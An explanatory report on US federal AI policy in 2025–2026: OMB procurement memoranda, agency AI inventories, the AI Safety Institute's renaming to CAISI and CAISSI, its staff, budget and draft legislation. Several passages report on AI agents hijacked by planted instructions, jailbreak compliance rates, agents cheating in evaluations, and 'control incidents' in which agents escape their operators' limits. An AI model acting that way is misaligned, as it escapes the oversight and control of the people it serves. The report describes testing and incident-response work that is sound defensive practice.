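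OMB's replacement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets no deadline for fixing existing contracts. It applies only to contracts that agencies advertised or extended from about the end of September 2025 onward.

The terms it requires are fairly demanding. A contract for the fraud model, for example, would have to:

- make the vendor support the minimum practices for high-impact AI
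- let the agency test the model regularly, with data that the vendor should not be able to see
- bar the vendor from training commercial AI on the agency's nonpublic data without explicit consent
- make it affordable to switch to another vendor

Hiding the test data matters because a vendor that had seen it could tune the model to do well on the test without improving its performance on real claims.

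M-25-22 also makes it federal policy to buy American AI where the law allows. M-24-18 included extra practices for generative AI and for systems that identify people by features such as their faces. M-25-22 has no equivalent section, though OMB promised to write "playbooks" on both.

### The 2026 contract clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, proposed a contract clause that would have overridden AI vendors' own terms of service. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), vendors would have had to give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The draft would also have barred their systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

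Earlier, the Pentagon had demanded that one AI vendor accept "any lawful use" of its product. When the vendor refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's list of approved suppliers. The draft would have made a similar demand of every AI vendor on that list.

The argument for such a clause is that elected officials, rather than companies, should decide how the government lawfully uses a product it has bought. But few laws deal specifically with AI, so a great many uses are lawful. Developers also train their models to refuse some dangerous requests no matter who makes them, and a ban on refusals based on "discretionary policies" could have applied to those safeguards too.

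The draft would also have written the administration's policy on ideological neutrality into contracts. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) explains that vendors would have had to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" that prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments". The government could have run automated tests on systems and suspended any that failed. If it ended a contract for this reason, the vendor might have had to pay for removing the system.

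GSA gave the public two weeks to comment on its AI clause, and companies objected. A revised draft in June dropped a ban on foreign AI components. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still disliked the neutrality principles and feared that the clause could exclude open-source AI.

GSA issued a narrower final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when a large language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and directly receives or produces government data. It therefore does not cover a contractor's internal use of a chatbot. The clause replaces the neutrality principles with a requirement that vendors make reasonable efforts to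 prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulation, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking.

### What agencies reported

The inventories grew quickly under both presidents. At the 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

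Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105 percent increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70 percent. The lower rate is better because it is based on a fuller 2024 count of 2,133, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The higher rate is based on an earlier count of 1,757, which left out some agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and Education.

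Even that rate overstates how fast agencies adopted AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which made up more than a quarter of the total increase, but NASA told FedScoop that this was mainly because it had changed what it reported. Most uses across the government were still pilots or not yet deployed, and about 9 percent had already ended.

The share of AI uses that agencies classed as risky fell from roughly 16 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025, although the number rose from about 340 to 445. Part of the fall came from NASA, which added hundreds of research projects and classed almost none as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14 percent.

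Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although M-25-21 presumed they were. If they had counted these as high-impact, the share would have been about 15 percent, close to the 2024 figure. The comparison is rough, because agencies could also rule out listed uses under M-24-10. But it suggests that agencies' decisions about individual systems explain much of the decline.

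Biden's deadline had also been flexible, and in 2024 OMB gave agencies up to another year to bring 206 AI uses into compliance, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. For the remaining systems, the requirement to comply or shut down had been in effect for only four months when OMB replaced the memorandum and set a new deadline a year away.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report their waivers. FedScoop's account of the results gives no total for the waivers, but it says several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline. Some added detail about their safeguards, and some removed the high-impact label from systems, which freed those systems from the minimum practices. Removing a label can be a legitimate correction, but the deadline also gave agencies an obvious reason to do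 it.

The published data contain little information about the safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that republishes agencies' entries, reports that for each required safeguard, about seven in ten agencies gave no information. A blank entry does not prove that the safeguard is missing, and most agencies had to publish their entries more than two months before the compliance deadline.

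### Why the framework survived, and what critics say it lost

In a fact sheet included in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the White House claimed that the 2025 memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from Biden's policy. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, titled its analysis *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Brookings is more accurate about the rules' structure, since nearly every office, report and procedure in M-24-10 has a counterpart in M-25-21. The White House's claim fits the change in emphasis toward faster adoption.

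Much of this continuity comes from statutes that require the inventories and OMB's guidance. Both new memoranda also cite Trump's EO 13960, so the framework they kept was not only Biden's.

The rules also suited the administration's goals. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes federal use of AI as a priority for both parties, and agencies need a way to check whether the products they buy work. The administration's main complaint about Biden's AI policy, that it burdened private innovation, applied less to these rules because most of the duties fell on agencies. Officials did complain about delays inside government. When the White House (2025) announced the memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

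Critics accept that much of the text survived but doubt that agencies still have to follow it in difficult cases. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an "extremely narrow" test, and that many agencies had used it to rule out systems on the list. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's AI policies, thinks the test confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. AI often informs a person who then decides, so it can be hard to tell whether the AI or the person provided the principal basis. She would instead ask whether AI was part of the decision.

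Their criticism is persuasive, though Biden's definitions used the same phrase. The check on how agencies apply it has weakened. Agencies used to send OMB each decision to rule out a listed system within 30 days, along with the evidence, and now do so only on request. They must still publish summaries, so outsiders can object. But M-24-10 never gave the public enforceable rights, and its safeguards depended heavily on OMB's willingness to press agencies.

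Friedler also found that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses of AI, published less about how it protects veterans than it did in 2024. She acknowledged that the department may be taking the same care as before without describing it.

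## How did the AI Safety Institute change under its new names?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but kept most of its technical work. Its staff still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and wrote voluntary guidelines. They gained tasks aimed at China and foreign regulation, and lost some that dealt with harm to the public.

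The second renaming, in autumn 2026, barely changed the center's tasks. The center changed more that year because White House officials became closely involved in running it. Officials also reportedly told it to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models.

### The first months of 2025

The institute's future stayed uncertain for more than four months after Trump took office. It did not take part in the Paris summit where Vance spoke in February, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

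In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium a revised cooperation agreement. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreement covered only joint work with NIST, so members could still study safety elsewhere.

At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick still talked about safe models when he described what he wanted the government to offer: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that the government would not regulate models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely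 the same responsibilities as before.

By 3 June the institute's new name no longer included "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the word appears only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had no regulatory power, so he was probably attacking Biden's AI policy as a whole. A week later NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the renamed center would remain part of NIST.

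### The old and new missions

No single document set out the institute's mission under Biden, so the second column below draws mainly on NSM-25 and the priorities of the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly.

| Task | Under Biden | From June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Main contact for voluntary testing | Main contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, and open to outside evaluators too | Kept |
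| Guidelines and standards | Voluntary, on safety and security | Voluntary, mainly on security | Kept, but narrower |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Test models for them | Test models for them | Kept |
| Models that act maliciously on their own or automate AI development | Test models for them | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Watermarking of AI-generated content | A priority for Kelly | Not named | Dropped |
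| Use of models to harass or impersonate people | Advise developers on it | Not named | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate task | Assess their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and foreign influence | Added |
| International AI competition | No separate task | Assess who is ahead | Added |
| Foreign governments | Cooperate with allies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Redirected |

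Early reactions stressed continuity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited the survival of the core mission to support from both parties, industry and the public.

Those descriptions fit the kept rows well but omit a change that matters for AI safety. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. His examples left out autonomous models and automated AI development, which were concerns in NSM-25. CAISI could still test for both, because Lutnick's list was open-ended and NSM-25 remained in force. But a focus on demonstrable risks gives staff less reason to look for dangers that no model has clearly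 shown yet. The best argument for the narrower list is that a small team should start with the risks it can measure.

The loss of work on fairness is less clear-cut. NIST had wanted consortium members with skills in fairness, but fairness was never central to the institute's tests of frontier models. The administration's objections to work on bias and misinformation affected NIST's wider AI program more, particularly the AI Risk Management Framework.

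The institute's international role changed more sharply. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Kelly's institute had talked with allied countries about a level playing field for companies, so it already had commercial aims. But CAISI had to protect American companies from foreign rules and "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Those duties will make it harder for CAISI to persuade other countries that its measurements are neutral.

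### Did only the name change?

The center's publications are a better test than its task list. Before the renaming, the institute's main public output included:

- reports with its British counterpart on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, in late 2024
- two drafts of guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models
- a technical post on hijacking AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools

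Since then, CAISI and its successor have published:

- reviews of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai
- a paper on the statistics of model evaluation, NIST AI 800-3
- a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST AI 800-4
- a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations
- practices for handling incidents with AI agents, written with two security agencies

Neither list is complete, but the published reviews clearly shifted from American to Chinese models. CAISI continued its research on methods. According to NIST's list of AI news, for example, CAISI argued in NIST AI 800-3 that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for analyzing their results. This helps with any evaluation, whether the aim is safety or competition. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, its AI service for federal agencies.

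*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, an October 2026 document by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the clearest evidence that work on AI safety continued. It is about AI agents that escape their operators' control. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents, without being told to, take significant actions that undermine the limits their operator has set. An agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because someone did instruct it.

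Under the recommendations described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. They should be able to stop an agent quickly, and should start or resume training only when company leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment. They should also notify the government of incidents, though nothing obliges them to.

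Models acting on their own were among the risks missing from Lutnick's 2025 list. NIST took up the subject before the summer's incidents with AI agents. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

The center therefore changed its priorities as well as its name, though its methods stayed nearly the same. Its staff kept developing the same kinds of tests and guidance, but they published more about foreign competitors and less about the American models that most Americans use.

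### The evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task.

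CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In another test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Its review of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, came out in July. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6,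 released about four months earlier.

To compare models over time, CAISI combined results from many tests into one score. NIST (2026) explains that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for two models whose scores differ by *d* points:

odds for the stronger model = 10^(*d*/400) × odds for the weaker model

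If the weaker model has an even chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 100 points ahead has odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64 percent chance. A model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. The scale makes it possible to compare models even when one solves nearly every easy task.

GLM-5.2 had mixed results on safeguards. It may have been more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

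In a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model's guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". Representative Ro Khanna quoted this finding in a letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026).

One reason to be careful with these comparisons is that jailbreak tests reveal only part of the risk from an open-weight model. NIST acknowledged that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. A low jailbreak rate protects the public much better when a company runs the model on its own servers and can block users. The DeepSeek evaluation partly addressed this problem by including one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

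The lag in months is also less exact than it looks, because it depends on which tests CAISI chose and on when the American model with a similar score was released. For GLM-5.2, the lag differed by about two months between general ability and cyber ability. A model's benchmark score can also overstate how well it does ordinary work, particularly if its developer trained it on similar tasks.

Readers have another reason to be cautious about CAISI's results, since Lutnick had told it to promote American dominance. But CAISI also reported that a Chinese company had probably released the best open-weight model, which was unwelcome news for an administration that wanted other countries to adopt American AI. The results would be more convincing still if CAISI published equally detailed reviews of American models.

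### The pause in publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's 2 June order on frontier-model testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

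On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the reports in a letter to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios (Budd, 2026). His office issued a press release on 30 June calling for publication to resume (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August to ask why the government had blocked CAISI's reports, and gave it until 1 September to answer. He also criticized the center for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. If he was right, the pause affected some of the work on China that Lutnick had made a priority.

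In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) went further, reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong, since NIST released the GLM-5.2 review on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, and the incident practices followed in October. The Associated Press also dated Congress's questions to August, more than a month after Budd's letter.

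The evidence fits a partial halt better. Officials may have exempted GLM-5.2 because it was Chinese, or they may have approved each report separately, but neither explanation has been publicly confirmed. Either way, the center could no longer count on being able to publish its findings.

CAISI has a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help attackers, and the June order relies on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. But CAISI could withhold the dangerous details and still publish a summary. Without even a summary, the public has to rely on developers' own accounts of how safe their models are, and outside researchers can't check the government's methods.

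### From CAISI to CAISSI

NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the research consortium it had set up under Biden. In a 2026 notice, summarized in its list of AI news, NIST focused the consortium on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

By October the body was called the NIST SI Consortium. Members of its Task Group 8 commented on the incident practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The group works on AI agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment (keeping an agent within the limits its operator has set), so the consortium was still doing safety work under its new name.

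"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump adopted for AI in September 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that he then ordered agencies to use it in official communications and documents other than statutes. By 30 September, NIST had titled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but in this order it means AI. The new name is therefore not evidence that the center had begun to study more advanced systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, except that "AI" is changed to "SI" and the list refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick had named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

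### Closer ties to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. CNA, which carried a Reuters summary, adds that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly.

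If that is correct, the White House was helping to run the center by about April, two months before the reported pause in publication. This does not prove that Kratsios or Cairncross ordered the pause. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and soften its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy group, linked the change to a wider habit of treating model safety as a national security matter. He argued that this approach encourages secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

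Other people saw an advantage in being closer to the president. A small testing body inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, however good its reports are, and White House backing could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. That backing could also help the center get a warning about a dangerous model quickly to officials who could act on it.

The center never had legal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of Commerce, and even under NSM-25 it had to report to the president. It did have some distance from the people who negotiated with AI companies and set the president's AI policy, because its staff worked under other managers in an agency known for neutral measurement. The new arrangement reduces that distance, even if nobody ever changes a finding.

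So far there is more evidence for the critics' view. The center has published less freely since the White House became involved, and no case is publicly known in which its findings changed a decision about a model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because the government would probably keep them confidential.

The center's influence also depends on who holds a few White House jobs. In November Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. In October he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and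 his chief of staff. Being close to Kratsios and Davies may therefore not be enough to give CAISSI a say in the most important decisions.

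## Who left the government, and what money and legal standing remained?

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, and over the next few months the government lost many of the technologists it had recently hired. The institute kept a small technical team and a budget of about $10 million a year. It went through two directors between April and July 2026 and then had only an acting head. By early December 2026, Congress had still not written the institute into law.

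### Who left, and why

Accounts of the losses often combine three kinds of departure that had different causes.

Political appointees leave whenever the presidency changes party, so most of Biden's would have left in January 2025 whatever Trump thought about AI. Kelly's exit roughly fits this pattern, since she had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House before leading the institute and left within weeks of the inauguration.

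The dismissals and buyouts of 2025 were unusual for a presidential transition. On 28 January the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered most civilian employees pay until the end of September if they agreed to resign. In February agencies began dismissing thousands of probationary employees, mostly people new to their jobs. Both measures applied across the civil service and were not aimed at AI.

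Others later chose to leave, though it is hard to know how freely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) mentions departures from the NIST center but doesn't say how many people left or why.

### Why recent AI hires were exposed

By October 2024, the White House claimed that the government had hired more than 250 people under EO 14110's recruitment drive. Revoking the order ended the drive without terminating anyone's employment.

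Most of these people were vulnerable to dismissal because they were new. Federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, or their first two years in some positions outside the standard hiring system. During that time an agency can dismiss them with little notice, and they have few grounds for appeal. To lay off permanent staff, an agency normally has to give 60 days' notice and rank people by factors that include length of service. An AI specialist hired in June 2024 was therefore much easier to remove in February 2025 than a colleague with ten years of service, even if the agency needed the specialist more.

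Some of the recruits also had fixed-term fellowships, which an agency could let expire. The government does not appear to have published how many of the 250 it dismissed, so claims that it lost most of them are difficult to check.

### Which cuts did agencies carry out?

In February 2025 news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, and that the AI Safety Institute could lose much of its staff. The following month NIST dismissed about 70. It also lost people through the buyouts. There is no reliable figure for how many people the institute itself lost.

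CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, dismissed about 130 probationary employees in February 2025. It later reinstated them under a court order but put them on paid leave. Buyouts and other departures reduced its staff more. By the middle of the year, press reports put CISA's losses at about 1,000 people, close to a third of its staff.

The government's digital service teams were small groups of engineers who helped other agencies build software. On his first day in office, Trump turned the US Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. About 40 of its staff lost their jobs in February, and 21 more resigned together in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a similar team with fewer than 100 people, and neither cut was reversed.

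Courts reversed some of the probationary dismissals for a few weeks. On 13 March federal judges in California and Maryland ordered agencies to reinstate thousands of people, and the Maryland order covered the departments that contain NIST and CISA. In April the Supreme Court suspended the California order and an appeals court suspended the Maryland order. The Commerce Department then dismissed some of its reinstated employees again.

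### Recruiting technologists again

In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a program that aims to hire about 1,000 technologists into government for up to two years. The program could replace some of the lost skills, but people on two-year terms leave soon after learning how an agency works.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, favors a similar approach for the NIST center. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who could test AI models were hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract them for "tours of duty" and acknowledged that this would take money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

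Some in Congress want to rebuild expertise at CISA too. In November 2026 Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, proposed a pilot program to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The program would address a shortage that the 2025 cuts probably made worse.

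### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he left after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March.

Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Giving up the equity removed the most obvious financial conflict of interest. The timing suggests that the dispute with Anthropic mattered more than any remaining worry among officials that he would favor his former employer. The episode will probably make recruitment harder, since most people who have tested frontier models have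 worked for one of a few companies.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Fall had most recently advised the deputy secretary of commerce, after three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July, three months into the job. The Commerce Department gave no public reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), but a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). If so, Fall's exit is weak evidence of a new dispute, but it also means the administration had not found a permanent director after removing Burns.

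NIST director Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of the center. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman still held both jobs in November. The center therefore had no full-time leader while the White House was becoming more involved in running it.

CAISI's technical staff changed less than its leadership. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But a small team can lose much of its expertise if just a few people leave.

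### The center's budget

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reports. Its budget therefore stayed the same under the new president, though inflation reduced what it could buy. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement that came with the 2026 spending law, which sets aside "up to" $10 million for the center and so does not guarantee the full amount.

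A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal technology, added about $5 million a year for two years. This is why some sources put the 2026 budget at $15 million.

The Associated Press article on ABC News puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British AI Security Institute's budget. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the center, a smaller gap because it also counts the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, even though most of the leading developers are American.

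The Trump administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, to speed up innovation and promote American AI abroad, according to NIST's budget slides (2026). But ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts the request for NIST as a whole at about $800 million, down from $1.85 billion. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs would have fallen by about 14 percent. The center works with those laboratories on standards, so it could have gained staff while losing colleagues it relied on.

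Congress had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The requested increase was therefore still a proposal.

IFP, a think tank, estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks on AI readiness under Trump's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bills on the center, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, though he has acknowledged that nobody knows the exact amount yet. IFP's estimate is not neutral, because it wants Congress to spend more, but $10 million is very little for a center expected to test American and foreign models, write guidelines and advise other agencies.

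### The bills to write the center into law

Congress made little progress in 2025 after the 2024 attempt failed. In July, senators introduced the VET Artificial Intelligence Act, which would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems. The bill does not address the center's legal status, and Congress Docket's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) shows no action after the bill's referral to committee.

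Obernolte restarted the effort in January 2026. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he argued at a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency. Kratsios supported him there but wanted the center to focus on standards. The administration had kept the center and was now willing to protect it in law, which weakens the idea that Trump's officials wanted to abolish it.

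On 26 February, four senators from both parties introduced a new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that had expired with the previous Congress. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would add the center to NIST's governing law and restore some of the work missing from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 list, including watermarking and cooperation with allied institutes. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had objected to parts of the earlier version.

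The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would also have moved the center out of NIST but kept it within Commerce, and the center would have licensed the outside auditors who check frontier developers. Most Democrats opposed the draft's freeze on state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into 11 bills so the less controversial parts could move separately.

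One of those parts was the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains these provisions:

- Commerce would have 60 days to establish the center within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation.
- The center would test models under voluntary agreements and would have no power to regulate.
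- Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- Commerce could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay each of them as much as the vice president.
- Congress could give the center $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.
- The whole section would expire five years after it became law.

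The bill would prevent a president from abolishing the center during those five years, but it would not have prevented most of what went wrong in 2026. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the text does not limit the reasons for dismissal, so officials could still have removed Burns. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so the pause in publication would also have been legal. A company's information could become public only with its consent, which may encourage companies to cooperate but would also let them block some of what the center could reveal about their models.

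The $20 million is an authorization, which sets how much Congress may provide later. It is more than the center has now but less than the $28 million the administration requested. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources say a House rule capped the amount at $20 million and stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The accounts differ on the procedure, but a cap would explain why the increase failed despite support from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat.

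None of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

| Proposal | Effect on the center | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VET Artificial Intelligence Act (July 2025) | None on its legal status; NIST would write guidelines | In Senate committee |
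| Future of AI Innovation Act (February 2026) | Places it in NIST's governing law | In Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Codifies it, moves it out of NIST and authorizes $100 million a year | A draft, since divided into 11 bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (June 2026) | Codifies it within NIST for five years and authorizes $20 million a year | Through House committee; no passage reported by early December |

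All the introduced bills will expire unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and Trump could still veto whatever that Congress passed.

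## Did the agreements with companies and foreign governments survive?

The company agreements survived and expanded to more developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models, and both renegotiated those agreements under Trump. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Cooperation with other governments also continued, though less smoothly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, and it reportedly dropped the request in October.

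### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the companies to study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working with its British counterpart.

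A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the institute's memoranda with the two companies as not legally binding, so a company that held back a model would have broken no law. The institute had no regulatory powers, and the announcement mentions no power to delay or block a release. The announcement doesn't mention confidentiality either, but the agreements very probably include terms on it, since a company would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model without them.

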